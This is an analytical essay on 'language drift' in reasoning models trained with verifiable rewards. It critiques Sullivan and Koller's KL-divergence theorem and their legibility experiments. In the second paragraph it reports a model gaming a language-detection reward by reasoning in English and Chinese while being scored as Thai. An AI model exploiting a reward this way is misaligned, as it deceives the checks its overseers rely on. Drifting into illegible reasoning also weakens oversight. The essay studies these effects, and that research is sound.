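An answer checker does not score the reasoning that comes before the answer, much as the reward in the translation game did not depend on whether the intermediate message was good English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several reports of strange reasoning text. DeepSeek found that its reasoning model R1-Zero wrote text that was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Rewarding the use of a single language made the text more readable but lowered performance. Another study found that reasoning models sometimes produce illegible passages, and that removing these passages makes their answers considerably worse.

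Bilingual people also switch between languages, so mixed languages are not necessarily a sign of drift. A missing KL penalty cannot be the general explanation for the mixing, because GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's model, includes one. None of these reports compares otherwise identical runs with and without the penalty.

Rewarding a model for using a particular language gives it a new way to exploit the reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that received a mathematics question in Thai and reasoned in a mixture of English and Chinese, but a language detector scored the response as Thai with more than 99.9999% confidence. The paper's training method includes a KL penalty and periodically replaces the prior with a newer version of the policy. Removing both features at once reduced performance substantially, but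 this does not show what the penalty contributed on its own.

Sullivan and Koller argue that some drift is unavoidable. They measure it as $\mathrm{KL}(h,\pi)$, where $h$ is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and they prove three results:

- Reward training on final answers allows unlimited drift, because the reward does not depend on the reasoning.
- Supervised training allows only limited drift, because the policy has to stay close to its training examples.
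- Any limit on drift also limits the highest reward that a policy can reach.

The last result sounds like a proof that accurate models must become hard to read, but it depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model reasons just as people do, except that it gives the wrong answer with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Its drift is

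$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-\varepsilon}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, although every line of its reasoning is as readable as before. In the direction of the KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,h)$, the same model is never more than $-\log0.9$, or 0.11 nats, from human text.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can cause all the drift in their theorem, but argue that on a question most people get wrong, a model that keeps typical human reasoning but gives the right answer must have changed what the reasoning means. But the model could instead use the reasoning of the few people who get it right. If one person in a thousand does, such a model's KL divergence from human text, measured in the direction the penalty uses, is 6.9 nats. The theorem therefore does not show that a KL penalty must reduce accuracy or that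 accurate reasoning must be illegible.

Their experiments give more direct evidence of drift. They trained three small language models on school mathematics problems, once with DAPO and once on human-written solutions, using five random seeds for each. Three other language models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer the trained model would give. Reasoning counted as more legible when these guesses were more accurate. The last column of the table compares models with similar accuracy, and a negative number means the DAPO-trained model was less legible.

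| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 |

For Llama and Gemma, reward training produced less legible reasoning than supervised training did, and the difference in accuracy does not explain this. Among copies of the same model that differed only in random seed, reward-trained copies were also worse at following each other's reasoning than supervised copies were, which suggests that each reward-training run drifted in its own way. This is a fair test of the two training methods, but the supervised models were trained to imitate human-written solutions, so their more legible reasoning is not surprising.

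Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a task is new to the model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had more to learn. But the three models also differ in pretraining, and a direct test would have given the same model both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Some apparent drift may be ordinary error. In their main example, the reward-trained Llama model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A model with 23% accuracy could make that mistake without changing what any word means.

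DAPO has no KL penalty, and Sullivan and Koller did not train a version with one. Their experiment separates the effect of reward training from that of supervised training, but it does not show whether a penalty would have kept the reasoning readable.
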